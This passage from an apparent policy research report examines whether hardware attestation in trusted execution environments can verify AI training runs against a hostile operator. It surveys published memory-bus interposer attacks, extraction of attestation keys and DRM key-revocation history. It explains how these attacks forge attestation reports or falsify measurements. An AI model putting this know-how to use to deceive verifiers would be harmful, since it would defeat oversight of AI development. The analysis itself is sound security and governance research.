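The second premise is more controversial, at least for physical protection. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) explains that the threat model for confidential virtual machines excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so users depend on a trusted cloud provider to host the machines. Yet the attestation report does not identify the provider. Intel (2025) says that whoever relies on the report is responsible for understanding how well the machine is physically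 protected.

Schneier (2025) rejects this division of responsibility in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, which discusses attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit between the processor and its memory. Schneier argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The Consortium's own analysis gives this view some support. It lists the infrastructure's owner, and anyone else with physical access, among the parties a TEE may have to keep out. It treats monitoring of the memory bus (the wiring between processor and memory) as a basic attack that is in scope, and excludes only sophisticated physical attacks, such as those that need long or invasive access.

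Intel nevertheless excludes interposers from its threat model, and kept the exclusion in its response to *TEE.fail* (2025), an attack on newer processors and memory. Schneier may well be right about what customers had reason to expect, but the manufacturer's position matters more to a verifier because customers' expectations don't make a chip more secure.

The assumption that the operator will patch is the easiest of the three to replace, because a verifier can reject any machine whose report shows outdated firmware. Someone has to enforce that rule, though. Gloria Z warns that people neglect updates and ignore revoked keys where security procedures cause friction, and, as an attacker, would look for that complacency first. A cheating operator, unlike a merely careless one, has a reason to keep a known hole open for as long as the verifier tolerates it.

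The third assumption is that the operator has no motive to tamper. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *Proof of Cloud*, where they treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They reason that a cloud company caught tampering with its servers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This is plausible for a company that sells computing to thousands of customers and has no stake in any one workload, but a prover hiding a forbidden training run has a very large stake in that workload.

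One objection to the third premise is that many regulated firms would never attack their own chips. A company that did so would risk prosecution and depend on every engineer involved staying silent. A firm might therefore understate a training run in a declaration but still refuse to have anyone modify a server. Attestation would work against such a firm much as it works against a cloud administrator, which is a real limit on the argument. But a verifier cannot tell in advance which firms would refuse to tamper with their hardware. The objection also does not apply to states, which do not prosecute themselves for work they have ordered and have no cloud customers to lose.

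*Proof of Cloud* attempts to strengthen attestation by linking the attestation report to a second certificate, issued by the data centre. A remote party can then confirm that the machine is in a known provider's building. This helps if the provider is independent of the prover, but if the prover owns the data centre, the second certificate comes from the party being verified.

Gloria Z is more hopeful, because an auditor would check an attestation in almost the same way as a customer's app already does. Companies that sell private AI services therefore have a commercial reason to fix many of the problems an auditor would face. Gloria Z regards the security flaws as numerous but fixable, but concedes that a company gains little from making its product robust against extreme adversaries. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own, even in the cloud,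 where the assumptions mostly hold.

### Five cases

| Case | Operator | Owner of the workload | Verifier | Is the threat model inverted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital renting a server | Cloud company | Hospital | Hospital | No, if the hospital trusts the company with the hardware |
| Games console | Player | Games publisher | Publisher or manufacturer | No, the designers already treated the player as the attacker |
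| Anonymous blockchain node | Unknown individual or firm | Customer | Customer or network | Yes |
| AI laboratory under domestic audit | Laboratory, or a cloud company it rents from | Laboratory | Regulator | Yes, if the laboratory runs the hardware or its host colludes |
| State party to a treaty | State, or a company it controls | The same | Other states or a treaty body | Yes |

The hospital's answer would change if it moved the server to its own basement and offered the attestation report to its patients. The hospital would then be the operator as well as the owner of the workload, and the patients would be outside verifiers. They would see a valid report whether the server was in the cloud or in the basement. *Proof of Cloud* describes this problem for customers of genomics firms and online banks, who cannot confirm that their data are on a reputable cloud.

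Using a system against its operator inverts the threat model only if the designers did not expect the operator to be hostile, as the games console shows. Anderson describes how Sony's PlayStation 2 used authentication chips to reject memory cartridges from cheaper competitors, and how its copy protection prevented owners from running altered software. Sony plainly designed these protections with the player as the adversary. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026) makes the same distinction between confidential computing and embedded devices, where the adversary often has physical access. A publisher that relied on the TPM in a player's PC for the same protection would be inverting the threat model, given what Safford said about the chip's limited resistance to its owner.

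The blockchain node's customer is separate from its operator and checks the report, as the hospital does. But *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which the people who supply the machines are anonymous, so they have no reputation to protect. An inversion can therefore occur even when the operator and the owner of the workload are different parties.

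A laboratory under domestic audit is the most favourable of the inverted cases. If it rents from an independent cloud company, the regulator can make much the same assumptions as the hospital. If it runs its own data centre, those assumptions fail, but the regulator has legal authority over the laboratory and can deter tampering in other ways. Ansari therefore rates workload attestation with TEEs as a strong fit for domestic regulation, but leaves it out of the core of a treaty system, which would consist of physical inspection, supply-chain controls and several mechanisms that do not yet exist in working form.

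A state party can be the operator, own the workload and write the law that applies to both. It may also have influence over a chipmaker, or fear one that answers to a rival. In 2003 Anderson imagined an American president in 2010 with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off all of China's PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on hardware vendors from a single country.

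### What different adversaries can attempt

The prover's capability does not affect whether the threat model is inverted. Ansari divides possible adversaries into three tiers by capability.

Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to attack mostly through software and logic, by altering firmware where secure boot is weak, restructuring workloads so that monitoring software misclassifies them, or exploiting errors in the code that checks a licence. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle stop this, and chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have both in some form. But the H100's security features were meant for clouds with many tenants, and the research organisation RAND warns, in a report Ansari quotes, that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

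Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions could add selective physical attacks, using tools already on the market to extract a key by measuring power use or electromagnetic emissions, or to disturb the chip's voltage as it checks a licence. Ansari uses this tier to question a design by Petrie that would spread thousands of licence-checking circuits across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari thinks that may be too few if each circuit must also resist such attacks, judging by smartcards and payment terminals.

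States have semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories that could strip a chip's packaging, probe its wiring, edit its circuits with a focused ion beam or reverse-engineer the whole design. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run. Ansari therefore proposes a standard that varies by tier. For commercial and non-state actors, cheating should cost more than complying, while tampering by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

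The tiers are useful because "secure" means little unless the attacker is specified. They are less reliable as a guide to what attacks cost. The argument that physical attacks do not scale applies only to attacks that must be repeated on every chip, and someone who extracts one attestation key may be able to sign false reports about many machines. Some physical attacks also do not need a state's laboratory. *Proof of Cloud* puts the cost of recent interposer attacks at under $1,000, which any company with a data centre can easily afford. Ansari's lowest tier is therefore a reasonable account of what most companies would be willing to try, but it understates what they could do.

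## Memory encryption when the attacker holds the machine

An operator who owns a server can fit an interposer between the processor and its memory. Everything the processor sends to memory then passes through hardware the operator controls, and only encryption protects it. Encrypted memory can offer three separate guarantees against such an attacker, but Intel's current server processors, in their default mode, offer only part of one.

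### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory has confidentiality if someone who sees the stored data cannot work out what it means. It has integrity if the processor detects when someone else has changed the data. It has freshness if the processor is guaranteed to read back the latest value written.

Memory can have integrity without freshness. Suppose the processor stores a ciphertext $c$ at address $a$ and attaches a checksum, called a message authentication code (MAC), computed with a secret key $K$:

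$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a, c)$$

Nobody without $K$ can compute the right $t$ for an invented ciphertext, so the processor will detect a forgery. But an attacker can save the pair $(c, t)$, wait until the processor has written something newer, and put the old pair back. The old pair passes the check because the processor made it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If somebody stops a new line from being written, the old page still looks valid.

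A processor can add freshness by including a counter $n$ that rises with every write:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a, n, c)$$

The old pair now fails because its counter is out of date. But the counters are hard to store safely. Every small block of memory needs one, so there are too many to fit inside the processor, and an attacker could roll back any counter stored outside it. The original version of SGX arranged the counters in a tree, with each level protecting the one below. The top level stayed inside the processor, where an interposer could not reach it.

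### Why servers lost the tree

The tree slowed programs down and took up memory. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, by the Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) and first published by Intel in March 2021, explains that the processor had to fetch several levels of the tree as well as the requested data. Doubling the number of counters stored inside the processor would only have doubled the protected memory. Adding a level to the tree would have multiplied the protected memory by eight, but would have required another fetch.

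Cloud customers needed far more memory than the tree could cover at an acceptable overhead. Intel had expected enclaves to be small, but developers had started to put whole applications inside them. Published figures for the old and new memory limits differ. *SecScale* (2024) gives 128–256 megabytes for the old design and 512 gigabytes for the new one, while *TEE.fail* gives 512 megabytes and one terabyte. The *TEE.fail* figures amount to a roughly 2,000-fold increase, which would need four more levels of tree at a factor of eight per level.

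Intel removed the tree instead. This left only a small encryption delay on each memory operation. To keep malicious software out, Intel added ownership bits like those in TDX and a startup check that no two protected addresses lead to the same physical location. According to a table by Johnson and colleagues, the old design protected integrity and prevented replay (the return of old data) against both software and hardware attacks, but the new one does so only against software attacks.

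This was a reasonable tradeoff for the operator Intel had in mind. Johnson and colleagues describe cloud companies that host other people's workloads but "do not want access to those workloads or their data". They also list DRM for premium video among the uses of the original SGX, and there the operator does want access. When Intel moved SGX from viewers' PCs to cloud servers, it removed the protections that mattered most against a hostile owner. It also dropped SGX from its newer PC processors, which *SecScale* says hurt products including ultra-HD Blu-ray.

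Intel (2026) rates its current server products in a technical paper on memory protection. "Default mode" below means what Intel calls logical integrity, which relies on ownership bits. The optional mode adds the 28-bit checksum described earlier for TDX.

| Guarantee against a physical attacker | Original SGX | Server SGX and TDX, default mode | Server SGX and TDX, optional integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
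| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |

Specialists knew about the gap years before anyone exploited it. In August 2020, Dr. Greg (2020) discussed draft Linux kernel documentation with other developers in *Document SGX micro architecture and kernel internals*. The draft warned that newer processors lose integrity and anti-replay protection, and noted that an attacker would need an interposer to take advantage of this.

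### Encryption that repeats itself

Confidentiality is only partial because the encryption is deterministic: the same value, at the same address and under the same key, always produces the same ciphertext. In symbols,

$$c = E_K(a, p)$$

where $p$ is the plaintext, and nothing on the right-hand side changes from one write to the next. An encryption scheme can avoid this by mixing in something new each time, but it then has to store the new ingredient somewhere in order to decrypt. Like the tree, that takes up space and bandwidth.

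Deterministic encryption works well against a thief who pulls the memory chips out of a server and sees each ciphertext once, but badly against someone who can watch the machine run and see when a value recurs. Intel accepts that such an attacker can gradually compile a dictionary of ciphertexts and what they stand for. Intel's processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks. A dictionary would be useless for random data, because each block has $2^{128}$ possible values, but much of the data a program handles takes only a few values. Wilke's dissertation on these systems shows that an attacker can learn about the plaintext even by just watching for changes in deterministic ciphertexts.

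Intel suggests that programmers mix random values into sensitive data. Doing so once only makes the dictionary longer. The values have to change with every write, which needs extra storage, so the software takes on the overhead that Intel removed from the hardware. The advice suits the hospital, which writes or chooses its own software and wants to protect its patients. It does little for an inspector, because the prover writes the software and has no reason to hide data from itself. The inspector mainly needs protection for the keys that sign attestation reports and the measurements that go into those reports.

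### WireTap and Battering RAM

In the autumn of 2025 two teams published interposer attacks on servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two standards in common use.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. The researchers extracted attestation keys from SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors by exploiting its deterministic encryption. According to The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025), they said that someone with such a key could pass for genuine SGX hardware while running code with no protection. The customer would receive a valid attestation report even though the operator could read the customer's data.

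Battering RAM interferes with memory traffic. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham carried out the attack using a device that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. It affected Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, neither of which protected the integrity or freshness of memory against a physical attacker. According to Intel, the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX was supposed to protect.

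Battering RAM also defeated a fix for BadRAM, an earlier attack that members of the same team published in 2024. BadRAM gave the processor a false memory size, using equipment that cost less than $10. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the team as saying that it could fake attestation reports from any machine protected by SEV. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including checks for overlapping addresses at startup. Battering RAM gets past those checks because it changes the memory layout later, while the machine is running.

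WireTap mainly broke confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly broke integrity. The Battering RAM team said that a real defence would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption, according to The Hacker News' *$50 Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel* (2025). Intel recommends its optional integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but not against WireTap, which makes no changes that a checksum could detect. AMD announced no mitigation.

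### TEE.fail

The two teams had attacked processors that use DDR4, an ageing standard, and are too old to support TDX. On 28 October 2025 a group from Georgia Tech, Purdue and van Schaik LLC extended WireTap to DDR5, the current standard. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD's Zen 5 server processors were affected too.

TEE.fail also exploited the lack of variation in the ciphertext, but its team obtained a more valuable secret than the key that signs individual reports. In a later summary of their work, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe how they extracted the server's own key, which Intel certifies and which in turn certifies attestation keys. With it they could create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report without a TEE. The machine they took it from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest level of trust,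 so a verifier who followed every step of the attestation procedure, including the check for old firmware, would have accepted the forged reports.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the team demonstrated this by getting a TDX report full of nonsensical measurements to pass verification. The post puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says three minutes, and notes that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. That requirement would be a serious extra obstacle for a physical intruder, but not for an operator, who already controls the kernel.

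AMD's Zen 5 processors partly defend against this with ciphertext hiding, which prevents a malicious hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory and so from compiling a dictionary. The feature restricts only software, so it doesn't stop an interposer from reading the data on the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine on SEV-SNP, even though the library's code is designed to take the same time whatever the key.

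Intel told the team that it cannot change the memory encryption engine by updating microcode, the low-level instructions that a chipmaker can replace after sale. Intel could still try to harden the few programs that handle attestation keys, but that would not be enough, because the team also took a secret directly from a customer's enclave without attacking Intel's attestation software. Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

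### DDRop

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an active attack on DDR5 memory. TEE.fail had been passive, and DDR5's redesigned commands had seemed to rule out active attacks like Battering RAM. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the team's claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

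DDRop exploits the lack of freshness protection. It drops selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if they were new. The old data decrypt correctly, so the encryption engine detects nothing wrong. The attack works against TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP, and the parts cost $159.

On TDX the team obtained two kinds of result, which matter to different people. The first, which matters to customers like the hospital, was access to another customer's virtual machine. The researchers read its memory in plaintext and then restored everything, so the victim's attestation status did not change. They demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode. The optional checksum should prevent it, because one virtual machine would be tampering with memory encrypted under another's key.

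In the second result, the virtual machine belongs to the attacker. The researchers started one with software of their choice, then replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate workload. The TDX module put the false measurement in its report, and the report passed verification against Intel's certificate chain. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the optional integrity mode does not stop this, because the altered records are encrypted under the attacker's own key.

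The second result is much more serious for AI verification. A developer hiding a forbidden run wants an inspector to believe that the approved training software is running when something else is, and has no interest in stealing a stranger's data from its own server. A false measurement in a genuine report would deceive the inspector in this way, and it leaves no stolen key for Intel to revoke.

DDRop would probably also be harder to notice than TEE.fail, because it runs the memory at full speed. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to suit its second-hand laboratory equipment, and a careful verifier might have spotted the change.

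No update can add replay protection to these processors, because the hardware has nowhere to keep the counters. In April 2026, five months before the disclosure, Intel's technical paper listed replay protection as absent in both modes. Restoring it would take new processors, and Chuang and colleagues think that encrypting a terabyte of memory without losing these guarantees still needs research.

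### From $170,000 to $159

For several years, the standard reply to worries about interposers was that only a well-funded laboratory could use one. Chuang and colleagues trace a cost estimate of around $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020). That paper's attack, Membuster, used the order of memory addresses, which travel unencrypted, to infer what a program was doing. It did not decrypt anything. Chuang and colleagues consider the estimate vastly too high. They spent less than $1,000 on outdated, second-hand equipment.

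| Attack | Systems affected | What the memory lacked | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025, DDR4) | SGX | Ciphertext that varies between writes | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025, DDR4) | SGX, SEV-SNP | Integrity and freshness | Under €50 | Read and write access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025, DDR5) | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Ciphertext that varies between writes | Under $1,000 | The key that certifies a server's attestation keys |
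| DDRop (2026, DDR5) | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Freshness | $159 | A false measurement in a genuine TDX report |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the attacks do different things and the $159 is the cost per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. DDRop has nine authors at four institutions, and their time must have cost far more than the parts. But they have released their designs, so later attackers do not have to repeat the research.

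An AI developer could have paid even the old estimate. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, a server with eight H100s contains $240,000 worth of GPUs, and DDRop's parts would add less than 0.1% to that. For a large developer, the fall in price therefore matters mainly because fewer people have to be involved. A $170,000 laboratory project needs a budget and specialists, and probably has to be explained to a manager, while one technician could buy the parts for DDRop on a credit card. These attacks weaken a fair objection to the argument from inversion, which is that a company tampering with its own servers would depend on the silence of many engineers.

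The objection still has some force at scale. Unlike a stolen key, DDRop works only on a server that has the device. To misrepresent a thousand servers this way, a developer would have to open each one, and somebody might talk or an inspector might find a device.

### Blockchains as a field test

Some blockchain networks provide evidence, not yet available from AI verification, of how TEEs hold up against operators with a motive to cheat. A blockchain is a ledger, normally public, that many independently owned computers maintain together. Several networks adopted TEEs so that their members could process private data without being able to read it. Many of these networks were permissionless, meaning that anyone, anywhere, could add a machine if it presented a valid attestation. Members could make money by cheating, so these operators resembled a prover more than a cloud company.

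Secret Network was one of the first widespread deployments of SGX for private smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Chuang and colleagues give its market value as $57 million. All its validators, the machines that confirm transactions, shared a single master key inside their enclaves, so any operator who extracted it could break confidentiality across the whole network. The researchers used their interposer to take a key from one node's enclave, then used that key to obtain the master key.

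BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks and handles millions of dollars each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of customers' orders without detection. They also broke the guarantees of every application built on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX, and used another computer's report to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads unprotected. WireTap had already affected Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE. A thread about it on the Polkadot forum is titled *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*.

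The networks' developers disputed how much this mattered in practice. Flashbots, which helps run BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory, and that its production system restricts operators to avoid such attacks. It saw no need to change its threat model. Secret Labs conceded that someone with physical access might forge attestations, but told users that neither data nor funds were at risk. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the extraction of the master key unless something other than attestation was keeping hostile machines off the network.

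Flashbots is partly right. Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, partly on test systems, so the results do not show how often real operators cheat. But Flashbots' defence also concedes the main issue, since if BuilderNet is safe because it restricts its operators, the restriction provides the security that attestation was supposed to provide.

Chuang and colleagues report that, after their disclosure, other TEE deployments also began to check that a machine is in a secure cloud, and that some are going further and listing the individual processors they will accept. These measures may well protect a blockchain, but they require the networks to trust a custodian again, which they had adopted TEEs to avoid.

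### Out of scope

The chipmakers do not dispute the results, but they hold that none of these attacks defeats a protection they promised. Intel said of WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or anti-replay protection against physical attackers, as its 2021 paper had stated. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD said much the same about Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It plans no mitigations, because physical attacks fall outside the threat model it published for SEV-SNP. Wombatech notes that Nvidia excludes physical attacks too.

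The companies are right about what their documents say. AMD points to a table in a January 2020 white paper, where it also asks readers to treat each description as a goal it "strived to achieve" and not as a guarantee (AMD 2020). Anyone who studied that table, or Intel's from the following year, would have known not to rely on SEV-SNP or server SGX against an interposer.

It is unclear how many customers studied them. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications had adopted server TEEs explicitly to avoid having to trust the operator. Some developers knew that physical attacks existed but believed that they required a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Others may have relied on the marketing. AMD's *Memory Encryption White Paper*, which describes an earlier stage of the technology, recommended full memory encryption where physical attacks are a concern, such as in government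 data centres, and promised "strong protection" against several threats, including the snooping of memory traffic. A customer who remembered that promise but missed the later table would understandably have had the wrong idea.

The attestation report gave such customers no warning either. Machines with and without an interposer both report the status "UpToDate", because the status describes firmware. Attestation was therefore most likely to mislead the people who used it as intended, by checking the report and ignoring who had sent it.

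The line between in scope and out of scope is also less firm than the bulletins suggest. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD acknowledges that a different attack needs physical access and lies outside its threat model, but says it issued mitigations anyway. It released them in December 2025, weeks after declining to address TEE.fail. The most likely explanation is that firmware could fix this problem but not TEE.fail. AMD also responds, as expected, to attacks that need only malicious software on the host. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one in which a cloud host could forge attestation reports, and AMD listed firmware updates for several generations of processor.

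The makers of the two main server platforms have said in writing that their products do not resist this kind of attack and that they will not fix those already sold. A treaty that relied on these products against a state would depend on a protection that their makers say the products lack.

### Who guards the data centre

The vendors' position still makes sense for most of their customers, because cloud data centres have fences, cameras and locked cages. An outsider who wanted to use DDRop against a hospital's virtual machine would have to get into the building, find the right server and open it without anyone noticing. Few criminals could do this, and most would find an easier way to steal the hospital's records.

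Insiders are the exception. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that their attack needs one brief visit to install the device and then runs entirely in software. They suggest that a rogue technician could install it, that someone could plant it while the server was in transit, or that the authorities could compel the operator to give them access. KU Leuven also mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. Even so, a cloud company has good reasons to screen its technicians and inspect its deliveries. Guards and encryption each cover part of what the other misses, so together they give fairly strong protection to a customer who trusts the company.

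When the prover runs the data centre, the guards work for the attacker, even if they are honest and know nothing about the deception. They admit the technician, who is an authorised employee doing an authorised job, and keep out the inspector, who has no appointment. Physical security that is excellent by commercial standards therefore makes cheating safer. Unlike an outside intruder, the prover also controls the host's software, can take a server out of service for as long as it likes, and can practise on identical machines that no inspector will ever examine.

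Inspections would restore only some of the protection. Shavit's scheme assumes that most attacks on a chip damage it, leaving evidence that an inspector can find later. But an interposer sits beside the processor and leaves it intact. An inspector who opened the server while DDRop was installed might see the device. After an attack like TEE.fail, an inspector may find nothing, because the operator can remove the equipment once it has the key.

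## Extracted keys and the limits of revocation

When an operator can extract a key without leaving traces that an inspector could find, the remaining defence is to revoke the key. This works well if the key belongs to one machine. If many machines share it, revoking it cuts off all of them, including those whose owners did nothing wrong.

The film industry has dealt with this problem longer than chipmakers have. Some secrets in its players were shared by every device, some were shared by every copy of one product, and some were unique to a single player.

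### CSS, AACS and HDCP

The Content Scramble System (CSS) protected films on DVD. Each licensed manufacturer received a player key, and each disc stored many copies of its own key, one encrypted with each player key. In principle, a studio could revoke a leaked player key by leaving the matching copy off new discs. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software player that had failed to hide it, and released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Others soon worked out the remaining player keys because the cipher was weak, so revoking the leaked one would have achieved nothing. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues) describes how the code spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such tools.

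The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects high-definition discs, planned for key theft. Each hardware player has its own set of keys, which the licensing body can revoke without affecting any other player, as its spokesman explained in a statement carried by CDRinfo. Copies of a software player shared their keys, so when somebody published one such player's keys in early 2007, the studios had to cut off every copy until its owner installed an update.

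*AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), from Princeton's centre for technology policy, describes what happened next. The licence agreement gave manufacturers ninety days' notice before a blacklisting to update their products. The first discs that rejected the leaked keys were due in shops about three months after the leak. A few days before they went on sale, SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, released a version that could copy them. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the studios had blacklisted all the others. The studios could blacklist that key too, but only after another ninety days, and SlySoft could prepare the next one in the meantime.

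Before the licensing body could revoke a key, it had to find out which one the pirates were using. Freedom to Tinker, a blog by Princeton researchers, explains the method, called traitor tracing. The licensing body makes a fake disc header that about half of all possible devices can decrypt, and tests whether the pirates' service can decrypt it. The result rules out about half the devices, and the licensing body repeats the test on the rest. About thirty tests would be enough to find one player among a billion. Jin and Lotspiech designed a version for IBM, described in *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, that can trace again after each revocation.

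High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. All of its security depends on one master key, a square table of secret numbers $M$ with 40 rows, which only a central authority is supposed to know. Each device has a public key $a$, made of 40 zeros and ones, and a private key $k_a = Ma$ that the authority computes for it. When two devices connect, each combines its own private key with the other's public key:

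$$b^{\top}k_a = b^{\top}Ma = a^{\top}Mb = a^{\top}k_b$$

The results agree because $M$ is symmetric, so the devices now share a secret. A device with an invented private key would get a different number and fail to connect.

The arithmetic that makes the results agree also makes the scheme fragile, because every private key gives 40 linear equations about $M$. Anyone who collects the private keys of 40 suitable devices can solve for the whole table. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2001. In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

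Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that anyone with the leaked master key could compute a valid private key for any device. An eavesdropper could then decrypt the video, and an unlicensed manufacturer could build devices that passed as licensed. Blacklisting did not help, because a forger could create another identity. Intel did not announce a replacement. According to TechSpot, it told reporters that a large installed base would keep using HDCP and that there were legal remedies against anyone who sold a device exploiting the leak.

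The leak of the HDCP master key did less immediate damage than DeCSS. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quotes an assessment that pirates could run CSS in software but would need custom hardware to exploit HDCP. The damage from a leaked key therefore depends on what an attacker must build to use it, as well as on how many devices share it.

### Does one break serve every cheat?

In 2002, Biddle and colleagues at Microsoft gave a general argument for why DRM fails. They assumed that some fraction of users will always manage to copy a widely distributed film or song, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. Under those assumptions, one unprotected copy can supply everyone. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

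The Microsoft paper also describes a weakness it calls "break-once, break everywhere", in which knowledge gained from breaking one device works on the rest, and gives CSS as the standard example. A system with separate keys in each player can avoid this weakness and still fail to protect a film, because anyone who breaks one player can release a copy that needs no key.

This argument applies only partly to attestation, because a pirated film plays without anyone's permission, while a forged report has to satisfy a verifier every time. The verifier also sends a new nonce with each request, so a cheat cannot reuse somebody else's forged report. Cheats could instead share the attestation key, which is much smaller than a film, or the technique for extracting one.

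A developer hiding a training run would have good reason not to share an extracted key, because it needs the key to stay valid and a published key is easy to revoke. Film pirates, by contrast, want an audience, though SlySoft also held its key back. Biddle and colleagues explicitly exclude military and industrial secrets, which few people hold, from their argument. A state that extracts a key for its own use is closer to that case than to DVD piracy. The greater danger for an AI agreement is therefore that one party will cheat with a key nobody else knows has been extracted, rather than that a leaked key will let every party cheat.

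Revocation also achieves more for attestation than for films, because a studio cannot recall a film that is already circulating. Once a verifier revokes an attestation key, future reports forged with that key are worthless, and if the verifier has kept the old reports, it can reopen every run that depended on the key. It cannot tell which of those reports were false, but it can demand other evidence, such as a training transcript to rerun.

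However, revoking a key may not undo what the prover gained from a forged report, just as it does not recover a leaked film. The prover keeps any secret that the verifier released because of the report, and a developer that used the report to hide a forbidden training run keeps the trained model. Revocation therefore protects an AI agreement only if it happens before the run finishes, or if the other parties can do something about a model that already exists.

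### Foreshadow and anonymous signatures

Intel's original attestation system for SGX used a scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which gave each chip a private key but made its signatures anonymous. A verifier could tell that a genuine chip in a large group had signed a report, but not which one. This kept services from tracking the PC owners who attested to them. The scheme includes ways to blacklist a chip, but someone first has to identify the stolen key or a report made with it.

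In August 2018, two teams working independently published Foreshadow, a software-only attack that exploits speculative execution, in which a processor starts running instructions before confirming that it should. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted the attestation keys from Intel's own Quoting Enclave. They then convinced a remote party that code they controlled outside SGX was running in a genuine enclave.

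Intel made reports anonymous to protect honest owners, but this would also protect a dishonest one. Because nobody could link a report to its signer, Van Bulck and colleagues warned that a single compromised machine could erode trust in all of SGX. They wrote in their conference paper that the extracted keys "affect millions of devices". Although the keys came from individual chips, anonymity made extracting them as far-reaching as leaking a secret that all the chips shared.

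Intel responded with a process it calls trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. It releases new microcode with a higher security version number, and its attestation service eventually stops giving full trust to machines without the update. A processor can derive keys for its current version and earlier ones, but not for later ones. An updated machine therefore gets new keys that the vulnerable version could not have computed, and an attacker who extracted an old key has to extract a new one.

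Van Bulck and colleagues stressed that Foreshadow exploited a bug in the implementation of SGX and did not undermine its design. Anjuna, which sells software for SGX, quoted this passage to reassure its customers. The point about the design is fair, but a verifier has to rely on an implementation. TCB recovery restored security against the known bug but could not protect against the next one. In 2020 the SGAxe attack recovered attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's server still trusted (The Hacker News, 2020).

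In later server attestation, each report contains an identifier for the individual processor, so the verifier can revoke one server without affecting the others.

| Secret | Who shares it | What one leak allows | Who suffers from revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP master key | Every HDCP device | Creating valid keys for any device | Everyone, since all devices need replacing |
| AACS keys of a software player | Every copy of that player | Copying all discs pressed before the blacklisting | Every customer who has that player |
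| SGX key under EPID | One chip, anonymous within a group | Reports that could have come from any chip in the group | The whole group, if nobody can identify the stolen key |
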